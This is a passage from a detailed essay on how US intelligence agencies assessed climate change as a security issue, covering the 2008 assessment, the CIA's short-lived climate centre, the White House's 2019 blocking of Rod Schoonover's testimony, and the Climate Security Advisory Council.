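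Members of both parties wanted the assessment declassified. Weisshaar (2008), in *Sparks Fly at Joint Hearing on National Intelligence Assessment*, reported that Democrats hoped declassification would help agencies and businesses prepare, while Republicans believed it would show how little the analysts had added. The day after the hearing, the two chairs and their senior Republican counterparts sent McConnell a joint letter. Fingar had defended the secrecy by arguing that publicly naming governments the agencies thought incompetent would make those governments harder to work with.

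### Trust without expertise

In his Stanford speech, Fingar described how Congress had persuaded him to take on the project. He condensed several conversations into one invented dialogue, which he said reflected them accurately. In it, a member of Congress asks for an estimate on climate change, and Fingar suggests the National Academy of Sciences or NOAA, the government's ocean and weather agency. She replies that Congress trusts the council to be objective. When Fingar objects that the council knows nothing about climate science, she asks for an estimate of the geopolitics instead, and he concedes.

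Fingar took the request partly as a compliment, since he had worked to restore confidence in the agencies' analysis after he took over in 2005. He also suspected that many Democrats wanted an estimate they could use to attack the administration.

The member's trust could not make the climate projections more reliable, because the council had not checked them. A reader who already knew the IPCC's findings learned nothing new about the climate from seeing them under the council's name. Reid Bryson's cooling forecast had likewise gained authority from the CIA's name in 1974. The council's name also did little to persuade sceptics. Hoekstra called the study a waste of time, and the conservative Daily Signal complained that the major newspapers had not mentioned the study's low confidence or its lack of secret intelligence.

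Trust matters more in the other half of the work, judging how governments would cope if the projections were right. Most members of Congress cannot test such judgments and have to rely on the analysts' competence and honesty. The hearing offers some evidence of honesty, since Fingar and his colleagues admitted that their confidence was low, declined to recommend policies and would not treat that spring's disasters as proof of their forecast.

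Yet Fingar also warned in the speech that intelligence officers have a built-in tendency to "hype" their findings, to get busy policymakers to pay attention and to protect themselves from the charge that they failed to warn. The climate assessment contained no secret reporting, so outside experts could have checked it for hype more easily than most assessments if they had been allowed to read it. But the agency heads had unanimously decided to keep it classified.

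## The 2008 assessment: its method and findings

The National Intelligence Council has never published its 2008 climate assessment. The public knows its content mainly from the statement that Fingar submitted to Congress that June. The analysts accepted the IPCC's projections, worked out what they would mean for particular countries up to 2030, and judged which governments could cope. They expected climate change to worsen poverty, social tension and weak government, but not to destroy any state by itself. They thought it would affect the United States mainly through trouble in other countries. In his lecture *Reducing Uncertainty*, Fingar (2009) said the statement contains the substance of the assessment except the names of the countries least able to cope. If so, the statement is a good guide to the analysts' conclusions but not to their evidence about any one country.

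### From global projections to American interests

Fingar compared National Intelligence Assessments to extended think pieces, which depend more on stated assumptions than on established facts. The main assumption in 2008 was that the climate would change as the IPCC had forecast in its Fourth Assessment Report of 2007. The analysts chose that report because the US government had reviewed it and scientists around the world respected it. The choice also gave them some political protection, since the Bush administration could hardly object to a document its own officials had reviewed. They relied mostly on a mid-range projection and added some newer peer-reviewed research.

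Fingar told Congress that his analysts had not evaluated the science of climate change, examined its causes or independently estimated how far it would go. In 1974 the CIA had in effect taken one side of a scientific dispute, whereas the 2008 analysts left such disputes to the IPCC. They could therefore study what a drought would do to a poor country without saying whether people had caused it. But analysts who don't evaluate the science may miss mistakes in it. Fingar's statement gives the recent warming in Asia as between less than 1°C and 3°C per decade. The global figure in the same document is 0.13°C per decade, so "per decade" in the Asian figure is almost certainly a slip for "per century".

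Because the IPCC's projections were mostly global, the council commissioned two parallel studies of about 60 countries, leaving out rich ones that it expected to cope. The Joint Global Change Research Institute, run by the University of Maryland and an Energy Department laboratory, did one study, and Columbia University's Center for International Earth Science Information Network (CIESIN) did the other. Both looked at water scarcity, the number of people exposed to rising seas, and overall vulnerability to climate change.

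Levy, Anderson and colleagues (2008) describe CIESIN's work in a public paper, *Assessment of Select Climate Change Impacts on U.S. National Security*. For sea level, they overlaid maps of population and elevation to count the people living on low land connected to the coast, in bands from 1 to 12 metres above the sea. Their vulnerability index combined the projected rise in temperature with each country's ability to adapt. For water, they compared present scarcity with projected scarcity under population growth, with and without climate change. They chose these three measures because comparable data existed for nearly every country, and warned that climate change could threaten American security in other ways too.

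The CIESIN team then used three measures to check which of the exposed countries were already prone to instability. The first was the number of years of major armed conflict in neighbouring countries between 1992 and 2005. A combined total of at least 30 years, such as ten in each of three neighbours, meant that a country was in a very dangerous neighbourhood. The second was the total severity of the country's own political crises over the previous 15 years, and the third was a World Bank measure of government effectiveness. The team counted a country as high-risk if it did badly on at least two of the three.

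| Measure | High-risk countries with the worst results |
|---|---|
| Number of people exposed to sea-level rise | China, Philippines, India, Indonesia |
| Warming combined with low ability to adapt | South Africa, Nepal, Morocco, Bangladesh, Tunisia, Paraguay, Yemen, Sudan, Côte d'Ivoire |
| Increase in water scarcity | Mozambique, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria, Iraq, Guatemala, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia, Somalia, China, Syria, Algeria |

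Only China and Côte d'Ivoire appear twice, so whether a country counted as endangered depended heavily on the measure used. Fingar expected the sea to rise by no more than 75 millimetres by 2030, but the lowest band on CIESIN's maps reached one metre. The sea-level counts therefore show who was exposed to storm surges and to much later flooding, not who would lose their homes by 2030. Levy and colleagues described the counts as a rough guide to relative exposure. Their data were worst in the lowest band, where the combined maps placed some people in the ocean.

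A country's vulnerability depended on its ability to cope as well as its physical exposure. About 74 percent of Dutch people live on land less than 10 metres above the sea, one of the highest shares in the world, but the Netherlands has the money and the government to protect them. In Egypt the share is 37 percent, but the government was much weaker. To judge such differences, the council and the Naval Postgraduate School in California brought together specialists on each country and region and asked them how well each government and society would cope. Fingar called this "obviously a subjective exercise". The council combined the experts' opinions into what he described as a rough matrix of vulnerability.

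The analysts considered the consequences for the United States only after this step. They asked whether an effect would directly reach American territory, an economic partner or an ally, and whether it might cause a humanitarian disaster that used up American resources. They then asked whether it would significantly weaken or strengthen one of four elements of national power: geopolitical, military, economic or social cohesion. They reported only effects that passed this test. A failed harvest abroad might not pass by itself, but probably would if American military aircraft had to deliver food for months.

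The threshold was fairly low. A "noticeable—even if temporary" loss of national power was enough, according to a council briefing paper quoted in *Climate Change May Challenge National Security, Classified Report Warns* (2008), published by State of the Planet, a Columbia news site. The test identified effects that mattered without comparing them with other threats, a comparison a president would have needed when deciding how to divide a budget. At the hearing, Representative Greg Walden asked whether the money America was sending to oil producers was a bigger security problem than climate change. Fingar replied that it was a different issue that he could not "size in a comparative way", according to the House transcript.

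### Why 2030

Fingar gave two reasons for stopping at 2030. The first was that climate change would have had visible physical effects by then, but looking further ahead would have required too many guesses about politics, economics and social cohesion. The second was that by 2008 governments could do almost nothing to change the climate of 2030.

This is because emissions affect temperature slowly. The oceans take decades to warm, carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, and no country can replace its power stations and vehicles in a few years. For the first couple of decades, a world that starts cutting emissions therefore looks much like one that doesn't. Fingar wrote in a footnote to his statement that the scenarios, including those with concerted cuts, "do not vary significantly over the next 20-25 years". *A Transatlantic Agenda on Climate Security* (2009), by the climate policy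 group E3G, which drew on Britain's Hadley Centre, includes a slide showing that emissions diverge radically between scenarios but the impacts only begin to slow after 2040. The analysts could expect about half a degree of warming over the next two decades in any of these scenarios.

This was very convenient for an intelligence agency, because the analysts did not have to predict whether China would accept limits on its emissions or whether the next round of UN talks would succeed. Above all, they did not have to predict what the United States would do, less than five months before a presidential election in which climate policy was an issue. They could treat the climate of 2030 as fixed and study how foreign governments would deal with it.

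The assessment focused on the period to 2030, but the harm that emissions cuts could prevent lay mostly beyond it. James Sensenbrenner, the senior Republican on the House global warming committee, pointed out at the hearing that most of the IPCC's worst cases fell in the second half of the century. Fingar's economic figures also showed larger losses later. In one model, climate change reduced global output by 0.3 percent a year by 2030. Even conservative estimates put the loss at up to 3 percent a year if the world warmed by 2–3°C, which many scientists thought could begin to happen by mid-century. Cutting emissions would therefore do little for national security before 2030 but could do much more afterward, a Benefit that a hurried reader might miss. The analysts did look briefly at the later decades, reasoning that what policymakers expected to happen then would influence what they did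 before 2030.

The short horizon removed uncertainty about how much people would emit, but not about how strongly the climate would respond to a given amount of carbon dioxide or where rain would fall.

### What the analysts concluded

The best-known judgment is that climate change alone was unlikely to cause any state to fail by 2030. The word "alone" makes this very safe, since states rarely fail for a single reason. If a country with a corrupt government and an armed rebellion collapsed during a drought, the analysts could still say they had been right. They expected climate change to do damage by worsening existing problems. Fingar did not publicly estimate how much worse it would make them in any country, although answering Lee Lane's objection that the effect would be small required such an estimate.

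The analysts thought climate change could contribute to conflict, especially over water, but more probably within countries than between them. When a congressman asked about predictions of war over the Nile and the Jordan, Burrows, one of the drafters, said such conflicts were not inevitable. He said disputes over rivers were not new and were less dangerous where countries had an agreed way to settle them. The analysts also expected harsher climates to give economic migrants more reasons to leave. Many would move to cities or to neighbouring poor countries, which might have neither the resources nor the wish to take them in.

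The indirect effects mattered most for the United States. More disasters abroad would mean more requests for American help, and relief operations would tie up transport and support forces that the military would need in a war. The Pentagon's new Africa Command was likely to face "extensive and novel operational requirements". At home, Fingar listed thawing ground in Alaska, water shortages in the Southwest, and about two dozen nuclear facilities at risk on the coasts. He cited an IPCC estimate that severe weather would cost the country tens of billions of dollars a year. Even so, in most models the United States gained slightly from climate change for a few decades, mainly because its farmers grew more.

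That gain depends on an assumption that Fingar mentioned only in his footnotes. Most plants grow faster when the air contains more carbon dioxide, but researchers had mostly measured this in controlled chambers or well-tended fields. Plants short of water or nutrients may benefit much less. The projected change in cereal yields therefore depends on whether the modellers included this effect:

| | With carbon dioxide fertilisation | Without it |
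|---|---|---|
| Asia | 10% fall to 2.5% rise | 2.5–10% fall |
| North America | 5–20% rise | 2.5% fall to 10% rise |

In the main text, Fingar gave the Asian figures without the fertilising effect and the North American figures with it. This made the contrast between winners and losers look larger than it would have if he had treated both regions the same way. North America does better either way, but without the effect some of the model runs showed yields falling, mainly in Mexico and less so in the United States, so the net American benefit was less certain than it sounded.

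Some of the most alarming figures also need careful reading. Fingar reported projections that climate change could put as many as 50 million more people in Asia at risk of hunger by 2020 and cut the yields of some rain-fed crops in Africa by up to 50 percent. Both figures were the upper ends of their ranges. He also said that between 120 million and 1.2 billion people in Asia, and between 7 and 77 million in Latin America, would experience some water stress in the 2020s. But he expected climate change to bring more water to parts of both regions, and attributed the continuing shortages there to population growth and rising consumption.

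The most disputed judgment was that climate policies might affect American security even more than climate change itself. Markey blamed the White House for it. Fingar told him that the operative word was "may" and that the analysts did not know. He was thinking, for example, of whether more nuclear power would make it easier for weapons to spread, and of how measures taken in India might harm Pakistan. The council had not yet studied such policies, so the judgment was a hypothesis that called for more research, and it did not belong among the findings without that explanation.

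It was nonetheless a sensible hypothesis for the period up to 2030, because governments could barely change the temperature in that time. The analysts could therefore leave out climate policy's effect on the climate, but they still had to consider its effects on trade, food, energy and diplomacy. Biofuel subsidies, for example, could change the price of maize within a year or two. Fingar expected that developing countries might demand the right to copy green technologies cheaply, as they had with HIV drugs. He also expected other countries to judge American leadership by whether Washington could build an effective global agreement on climate. He recommended no policy, but supporters of an agreement could easily cite that prediction.

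### Low confidence and missing data

Fingar attributed the council's low to moderate confidence to a "cascade of uncertainties". The climate projections were uncertain, the effects of climate change on each country were more uncertain, and the experts' opinions about how governments would cope were uncertain too. These uncertainties compound, so if each of three steps had an independent 80 percent chance of being about right, there would be only a 51 percent chance that all three were.

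Mike Thompson, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, pointed out that one rating for a whole document combines its stronger and weaker parts. The analysts had a much better basis for saying that the world would warm than for saying which governments would cope badly. Rating each judgment separately would have weakened the sceptics' complaint that the council simply "didn't know". Burrows said he was highly confident in the method, which is compatible with low confidence in the results, because even a sound method can be limited by too little data.

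The worst scientific gap was in regional detail. Fingar wanted better models of how local climates would change, especially rivers and extreme weather, and better information on the physical, economic and political effects within countries. For many countries the data did not exist, and the council reported this as an "intelligence gap", the term analysts use when they ask for more information to be collected. He also wanted studies of changing storm tracks and of how vulnerable farming was. He thought universities and other government departments could do much of this work without secret information.

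The gap in understanding human behaviour was harder to close. More rain gauges and faster computers can improve a rainfall projection, but they help much less in predicting whether a president will share scarce water fairly or give it to his supporters. Fingar asked for research into modelling how individuals and societies act, which would have to combine social, economic, military and political models. Until such models existed, he said, forecasting a society's future would remain "an imprecise science" that relied on scenarios.

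A mid-range projection also does little to warn of unlikely disasters. Mowatt-Larssen of the Energy Department told the hearing that the classified text discusses tipping points, at which the climate might change abruptly, as something that could dramatically alter the assessment. Intelligence officers normally spend a lot of time on improbable but severe dangers, such as a surprise attack. In this study, the comparable dangers seem to have been illustrations, while the main analysis used the mid-range projection.

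The council planned three further studies. One would look closely at selected countries and regions. Another would use scenarios to explore the security effects of relying mainly on carbon capture, biofuels, other renewables or nuclear power. The last would examine how climate change might shift the relationships between major powers. Fingar thought Russia might benefit, for example. The council planned to include some of this work in its next *Global Trends* report, on the world in 2025.

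### Why a study of public sources became secret

The agencies classified the assessment as "confidential", the lowest and a rarely used level of secrecy. According to State of the Planet, the original plan was to publish it. People close to the work said that officials changed their minds for fear of angering governments it assessed unfavorably. Richard Engle, a senior science officer in the DNI's office, said the analysts "had to be very specific" because they wanted to produce something policymakers could act on.

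Fingar's stated objection to publication was also that it would name vulnerable countries. At Stanford he said that officials should have time to decide how to distribute aid, for instance whether to favor the governments that needed it most or those that would use it best, before the countries on the list began pressing for it. He had told the hearing that publication might offend governments Washington had to work with, and at Stanford he added that it might cause trouble in places where American companies hoped to invest. He also feared that it would "fire the starting pistol" for an exodus from countries whose governments the council expected to fail their people.

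Four committee leaders were not persuaded and wrote to the DNI the day after the hearing. In *Joint Letter to National Intelligence from Markey, Eshoo, Sensenbrenner, Issa*, Markey, Eshoo and colleagues (2008) cited the executive order on secrecy, which forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment to "any person, organization, or agency". They noted that Washington regularly publishes reports on corruption and human rights abuses abroad, and that vulnerable countries could use the assessment to prepare. These points weaken Fingar's case but don't settle the matter, because the same order allows officials to classify information whose release would damage foreign relations, and a government that feels insulted may well become less cooperative. The committee leaders' stronger point was that nobody had explained how the feared exodus would harm American security.

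Some of the countries' names became public because the council let outside researchers publish the findings they had contributed, as Columbia Magazine's *Greenhouse Blowback?* reported. CIESIN's lists of vulnerable countries came out within a week of the hearing. Those lists might differ from the council's own, and they left out its judgments of individual governments. An ambassador could dismiss a university's ranking more easily than a judgment by 16 American intelligence agencies. But the council later weakened this case for secrecy too by publicly naming countries of particular concern in its 2021 estimate.

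In *Hidden cost*, Santarsiero (2025) emphasized that inconsistency when she argued for release. She directs the climate transparency project at the National Security Archive, which had requested the assessment from ODNI under the Freedom of Information Act by February 2025. The Archive argued that the low classification meant the text contained nothing about secret sources or methods. Santarsiero also reported that former senior intelligence officials considered the 2008 assessment "far superior" to the 2021 estimate. That judgment is hard to reconcile with Fingar's remark that only the names of countries are missing from his public statement, unless the assessment is valuable mostly for what it says about those countries.

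In June 2025 the National Security Archive (2025) still described the 2008 assessment as secret. The group's *The Climate Security Threat* (2026) published four climate records it had obtained under the same law, all about the Biden administration's policies. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that ODNI has released the assessment.

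## 2009 to 2020: a secret CIA climate centre, routine warnings and a blocked testimony

The National Intelligence Council had described its 2008 assessment in public, but the CIA refused to release any studies from the climate centre it opened in 2009 and closed in 2012. The intelligence agencies kept warning about climate change, and by 2019 these warnings were a routine part of the yearly threat assessment, even under a president who rejected them. In June 2019 the White House kept a State Department analyst's written testimony out of the record of a congressional hearing, mainly because of the climate science in it. Six months later Congress created a council to bring intelligence analysts and government scientists together.

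### The CIA's climate centre

The CIA, then directed by Leon Panetta, announced its Center on Climate Change and National Security on 25 September 2009. Hazlett's *CIA opens Center on climate change and national security issues* reproduced the short press release. The centre was a small unit, led by senior specialists from the agency's analysis and technology branches, that was to study the effects of climate change on national security, not the science. Its topics included water shortages, population shifts, changing crop yields and the spread of diseases such as malaria, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *National Security and Climate Change*.

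Eleven days later the Senate voted on whether to bar any funding for the centre. John Barrasso, a Wyoming Republican, had proposed the ban as an amendment to a defence spending bill, according to the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2010*. In his press release *CIA Climate Change Center*, he asked whether someone in a dark room watching satellite video of northern Afghanistan would soon be watching polar ice caps instead. He also argued that the agencies already monitoring the climate could give the CIA any information it needed. The amendment failed by 38 to 60. All 38 supporters were Republicans, and only two Republicans voted against it, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 307*.

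The centre's secrecy then gave people who favoured climate research a reason to doubt it too. In September 2011 the CIA refused a request from Jeffrey Richelson, an intelligence historian, for the centre's studies of the effects of global warming. It said it had found relevant material but that all of it was classified. The Federation of American Scientists (2011), which monitors government secrecy, accepted that some climate records might deserve protection, for example if they revealed how the agency collected information, but did not believe this could be true of every passage in every study. It suggested giving the centre's funding to someone else. At about the same time, the National Intelligence Council published papers on climate change to 2030 that it had commissioned from outsiders, with a note that they did not represent official positions.

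The Defense Science Board, a panel of experts that advises the Pentagon, was a more influential critic. According to CNAS's *Read This Now* (2011), Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, ordered a study of climate and security in April 2010. The report by the board's task force, *Trends and Implications of Climate Change for National and International Security* (2011), lists two CIA officials among the participants, one of whom gave a presentation on the centre.

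The board nevertheless recommended that the Director of National Intelligence set up a new group to study how climate change would affect politics, economies and American security, which was roughly what the centre already did. Unlike the centre, the new group would cooperate with people outside government and share most of its work with them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Intelligence Org on Climate Change is Needed, DSB Says* (2011) quotes the board's reasoning that much of the expertise was in universities, companies and non-profit groups, and that "compartmentalizing climate change impact research can only hinder progress".

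### What secrecy cost

Secrecy usually does little harm to the accuracy of an intelligence agency's work, because the people who know most about a foreign missile are either the agency's own analysts or the foreigners who built it. But most of the people who could spot a mistake about climate change were outside scientists without security clearances. In *New report on climate change and security* (2011), the climate scientist Judith Curry quoted an account saying the board had concluded that the agency's isolation was making it miss the latest science.

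An error in the IPCC's 2007 report shows how this could happen. The report said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was far too early. Because the report was public, glaciologists could challenge the date, and the IPCC withdrew it in January 2010. If a CIA analyst had used the same date in a secret paper on water disputes between India and Pakistan, no glaciologist could have objected, and the analyst would have had to notice the correction without help, perhaps in the news.

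Fingar's case for secrecy in 2008 was stronger, because it concerned judgments about particular governments. But the CIA could have withheld such judgments and released its scientific assumptions for outsiders to check. The MEDEA scientists, who were working with the agencies again by then, could also have read the secret drafts, though a few dozen cleared scientists can't cover every specialism.

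Secrecy may also have left the centre with fewer defenders, because its supporters had no published study to show that it was worth the money. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Terrified CIA Urged To Shed Secrecy About Climate Threats* (2011) suggested that the agency was hiding its work from Barrasso and other powerful Republicans, who had put the centre on a list of 11 climate programmes they wanted to end. If so, the secrecy was understandable but didn't help much, since these opponents already knew the centre existed.

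The centre closed sometime in 2012, but the CIA confirmed this only in November, when Annie Snider of the trade publication Greenwire reported it. Todd Ebitz, a CIA spokesman, said in *CIA closes dedicated climate change unit* (2012) that the closure was part of "a broader realignment of analytic resources". He said a dedicated team would continue the work in a new office for economic and energy questions, with its mission and resources "essentially unchanged".

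Greenwire's sources said that the centre had also received little support inside the agency after Panetta left. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Amid Budget Scrutiny, CIA Shutters Climate Center*, which reports their account, adds that the intelligence budget was shrinking. People close to the centre guessed that the CIA might have closed it before Congress could cut it, according to CNAS's *CIA Shutters Climate Center, But Continues its Work* (2012). These explanations are compatible, but none is well documented. Outsiders also could not check Ebitz's assurance that the work continued, because the CIA had never shown anyone the work. Barrasso was satisfied, and The Week's *CIA closes its climate change office* quotes him calling the centre "unnecessary, wasteful, and totally out of place".

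### Stress tests and routine warnings

The most substantial outside advice on method came from the National Research Council, then the research arm of the National Academies, which advise the government on science. According to Earthzine's *Aware of the Threat*, the council's 280-page study for the intelligence agencies, *Climate and Social Stress* (2013), was meant to help them better assess the security risks of climate change.

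The study's committee recommended that the government build a lasting system for monitoring climate-related threats. It would have to track more than temperature and rainfall, because a drought's harm also depends on how many people it reaches and how well they can cope. The committee also wanted the intelligence agencies to regularly stress-test countries, regions and important global systems. Bank regulators similarly test whether a bank would survive a deep recession, without predicting one. An analyst could ask what would happen in Egypt if the wheat harvests in Russia and Ukraine failed in the same year and bread prices doubled.

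A stress test improves on the mid-range projection of 2008 because it starts from a severe event, and analysts can learn from it even when nobody knows how likely the event is. But any country will fail a harsh enough test, so officials still need some idea of how probable the scenario is before they spend money preparing for it.

In September 2016 the National Intelligence Council issued a short unclassified paper on the security implications of anticipated climate change. The council expected wide-ranging challenges for the United States over the next 20 years, including unstable countries, higher food prices, disease and sudden, unexpected changes in the climate. It was now publishing, in general terms, the kind of conclusions it had kept classified in 2008.

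The warnings continued after the presidency changed four months later. Dan Coats, a former Republican senator and Trump's first DNI, warned in his 2018 threat assessment that warming, pollution and water scarcity could fuel discontent and possibly upheaval. Planetizen noted that the 2019 edition was the third under Trump to include climate change. *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change* (Sikorsky, 2026) quotes that edition's main judgment, that environmental damage and climate change were "likely to fuel competition for resources, economic distress, and social discontent".

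This forecast is hard to get wrong, because some discontent somewhere will always have a drought among its causes, and the analysts did not say how much climate change would add or where. The passage is better evidence of the agencies' independence than of their forecasting skill. Coats sent it to Congress in January 2019, while the president was using a cold snap to mock the idea of global warming. Sikorsky, who has criticised the later omission of climate, agrees that the agencies kept their independence in Trump's first term. That independence soon came under pressure from inside the White House.

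### William Happer's panel

William Happer was a Princeton physicist with a distinguished record in atomic physics and no formal training in climate science. He had founded the CO2 Coalition, which argues that more carbon dioxide would benefit the world. In September 2018 he joined the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign policy and security. In February 2019 a leaked paper revealed a plan for a 12-member Presidential Committee on Climate Security. The Associated Press' *Climate change doubter is leading effort to advise Trump* (2019) reported that the committee would examine the scientific accuracy of existing government climate reports and advise on what climate change meant for security.

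National Geographic (2019) reported that two scientists from outside government would chair the committee and that Happer would only be a member, though opponents often described him as its future chairman. But according to Eos, the draft order would have had the committee advise the president through Happer, so he would have controlled how its conclusions reached Trump.

The CIA's reliance on Bryson in 1974 had shown that some kind of outside review was a reasonable idea. Andrew Holland of the American Security Project, one of the plan's critics, told Eos he would have no problem with a committee that worked in good faith. He wanted to know who its members would be and whether it would keep a public record.

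The reason to doubt the panel's good faith is that Happer's own allies expected it to reach a particular conclusion. *Death of climate panel prompted Happer resignation* (Waldman, 2019) quotes Myron Ebell, who had led Trump's transition team for the Environmental Protection Agency. He said the goal was for the panel to expose the government's National Climate Assessment as "junk science", so that the administration could then reopen the endangerment finding, the scientific basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases.

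In early March, 58 former military and national security officials, including the former defence secretary Chuck Hagel, wrote to Trump to oppose the plan. They argued that it would impose "a political test" on the science agencies' reports and so weaken the security assessments that depended on them. The Center for Climate and Security, a think tank, had helped to organise the letter. According to the centre's *Leading Climate Denier Departs National Security Council* (2019), reporters had by then heard that the White House had dropped the first version of the order and might exempt defence and intelligence assessments from review.

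The panel failed mostly because of opposition within the administration. Waldman's *How a climate critic landed in the White House* (2019) names four senior officials who resisted it, including the president's science adviser, Kelvin Droegemeier, and his chief economic adviser, Larry Kudlow. Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, supported it. Waldman later reported that several officials warned that an open attack on climate research could hurt Trump in the 2020 election, and that the White House shelved the plan in the summer of 2019. One of Happer's associates recalled Trump asking at a meeting how the committee "that I approved" was getting on. Happer left in September, and a senior official told the Associated Press (2019) that he was returning to academia.

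The outcome was good for the intelligence agencies, but it is weak evidence that they are protected. Happer's opponents in the White House stopped him because they thought his plan was bad politics, and they might have judged the politics differently in another year.

### Rod Schoonover's testimony

While his panel was stalled, Happer had a chance to review one intelligence document himself. The House Intelligence Committee had called a hearing on climate and national security for 5 June 2019. One of the three witnesses was Rod Schoonover, a former chemistry professor who was a senior analyst in the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research. The small bureau is known for its independence, partly because it dissented from the 2002 estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

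Schoonover's *Statement for the Record* (2019) followed the 2008 approach quite closely. He used the same low threshold for a security concern and also thought that climate change alone was unlikely to make a state fail. He differed from his predecessors mainly by including more of the science, with about five of his 12 pages covering measured warming, projected changes, nine possible tipping points and two dozen ways in which climate could harm societies. He ended with a stronger warning than Fingar's, saying that unless something substantial intervened, he saw few plausible futures without "significant – possibly catastrophic – harm".

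White House staff routinely review officials' testimony before Congress receives it. In this case the National Security Council, the budget office and the Office of Legislative Affairs objected. The draft came back with about 30 margin comments, most from the National Security Council. Two people familiar with the document said Happer wrote the council's comments, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019), which carried reports from The New York Times and The Washington Post. The table gives some of the comments.

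| Schoonover's draft | National Security Council comment |
|---|---|
| The climate is moving outside anything in human experience | It warmed faster around the year 1000, when the Norse settled Greenland |
| 18 of the last 20 years were the warmest on record | Someone had "fiddled with" the temperature data |
| The oceans are becoming more acidic | The change is trivial, and the word "acidification" is propaganda |
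| Nine tipping points could transform the Earth's systems | "Tipping points" is a slogan "for the scientifically illiterate" |
| The analysis relies on peer-reviewed research | Consensus in such research "has nothing to do with truth" |
| Farming will suffer most near the equator | The tropics will hardly warm, and extra carbon dioxide helps crops |

Another comment called the whole text "not objective testimony at all". The commenter also brought up the 1970s predictions of a new ice age, as critics of climate science had done for years.

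Few of the scientific objections hold up. On the oceans, for instance, the comment put the fall in average pH at about 0.1, from 8.1 to 8.0, and pointed out that pH varies more than that with depth and time of day. But pH is a logarithmic scale, so a fall of 0.1 means about 26 percent more of the hydrogen ions that make water acidic. A small shift in the average can also matter a great deal when local values vary, just as a small rise in average sea level makes the highest tides more damaging.

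Other White House comments were reasonable editorial questions that would not have caused a scandal on their own. The reviewers asked which computer models a projection came from, what source supported a chart of social harms, and whether a diagram meant that climate was the main cause of instability or one of many. Schoonover's text answered the last question, but it was sensible to ask, because describing climate as a threat multiplier easily turns into describing it as a cause.

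The Office of Legislative Affairs proposed the heaviest cuts and made the final decision. It wanted to remove the five pages of science, including the section headed "Scientific Baseline", arguing that they did not directly address the subject of the hearing. The bureau refused. On 4 June Daniel Greenwood, a deputy assistant to the president in that office, emailed that the text still focused heavily on the science and could not be cleared because it did not reflect "the coordinated IC position, or the administration's position". Another official said that it did not "jibe" with what the administration wanted to do on climate change, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *White House blocked intelligence agency's written testimony on climate change* (2019). In public, the White House said only that it did not comment on internal policy reviews.

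Greenwood was right about coordination. In a note at the end of the draft, the bureau appears to say that it wrote the text without coordinating with the other agencies. But readers could tell from the note whose view they were getting, and Schoonover was appearing on behalf of his own bureau. The White House also allowed the spoken version, which was no better coordinated.

The treatment of another witness also counts against this explanation. Peter Kiemel of the National Intelligence Council submitted a written statement in which he also cited federal science agencies and peer-reviewed journals for a long-term warming trend, The Cipher Brief reported. The White House allowed the committee to receive it. So the administration accepted a sentence or two of climate science in an intelligence document, but blocked five pages of it that ended with a warning of catastrophe.

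The remaining reason was that the text contradicted administration policy. That would be a normal objection to testimony from a policy official, but Schoonover was an intelligence analyst and had recommended no policy. The disputed pages were mostly measurements and projections from the government's own scientists and the IPCC. Norman Ornstein of the American Enterprise Institute said the White House commonly checks agencies' testimony against its policies, but that he had never heard of it blocking basic facts.

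State Department officials told the committee several times, as late as the morning before the hearing, that a written statement was coming. That evening they said there would be none and gave no reason, according to a letter from the committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, published by YubaNet (2019). Schoonover was still allowed to speak for five minutes, and said that the Earth was "unequivocally" warming. Members heard his conclusion, but the permanent record did not include the evidence for it. Ornstein pointed out that a written statement is a department's formal position, while people can take a spoken presentation as one person's opinion.

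Within days The New York Times published the draft with its comments, which probably brought it more readers than a routine congressional document would get. The leak also made this an unusually clear case of politicization, because outsiders could see the original text, the proposed cuts and the reasons officials gave one another. Schiff demanded the bureau's drafts and its correspondence with the White House by 21 June and threatened to compel their release.

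Schoonover resigned on 12 July. The World Resources Institute's *The White House Blocked the State Department's Testimony on Climate and Security* (2019) describes an event at the end of that month where he was asked whether the White House had suppressed science and answered, "It felt like it." According to Eos, he also told the audience that in 25 years he had never seen some of the suggested changes in a mainstream climate article. He asked where an intelligence officer was supposed to look for climate science if not in journals and the government's own assessments.

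Unlike the Bush administration in 2008, White House staff in 2019 attacked the underlying science. Intelligence analysts cannot easily resist this, because they can only point to the scientists who did the research. Schoonover's bureau refused to change his text and lost the chance to submit it as a result.

### The Climate Security Advisory Council

Some House members wanted to connect analysts more formally with scientists. A bill introduced that year would have created a Climate Security Intelligence Center. According to the American Security Project's *House Proposes Intelligence Council Devoted to Climate Security*, the intelligence bill introduced on 26 June, three weeks after the hearing, replaced the centre with an advisory council that would expire after four years. Congress passed this version as part of the annual defence act, which Trump signed into law on 20 December 2019.

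The provision, now in the U.S. Code as *Climate Security Advisory Council*, requires the DNI to set up the council and appoint its members. An official from the National Intelligence Council chairs it. The other intelligence members are the lead climate analysts of the CIA, the State Department's intelligence bureau, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and the intelligence offices of the Energy and Defense departments. At least three members must come from federal bodies outside the intelligence community that predict the climate, observe the Earth or coordinate research on environmental change.

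The council is meant to help analysts with climate questions, coordinate data and analysis between the intelligence and science agencies, and make sure the IC gives climate change enough priority. Its members must meet at least quarterly. They exchange data, identify which methods of analysis have worked, recommend training, and work out which developments should count as early warnings of instability. In 2020 Congress added a requirement for a yearly report to its intelligence committees, and in 2022 it required the report to mention any obstacles to the council's work.

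The National Academies also set up a roundtable to support the council, as their *Climate Security in Central America* (2024) describes. Its tasks include studying abrupt and neglected climate risks and understanding how people behave under environmental stress, a gap that Fingar had complained about in 2008.

This arrangement dealt with much of what the Defense Science Board had criticised in 2011. Scientists could now question the analysts' assumptions before a document was finished, and they later did so for the 2021 estimate. It gave much less protection against a repeat of what had happened to Schoonover, because the council has no say over what the White House lets witnesses submit, and its scientific members work for agencies whose heads answer to the same president. The DNI also chooses those members, so a director who disliked the subject could pick people who shared that view.

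The council was not permanent either. Congress first extended it to the end of 2025, then in December 2023 brought its end date forward to 31 December 2024.

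## The 2021 National Intelligence Estimate

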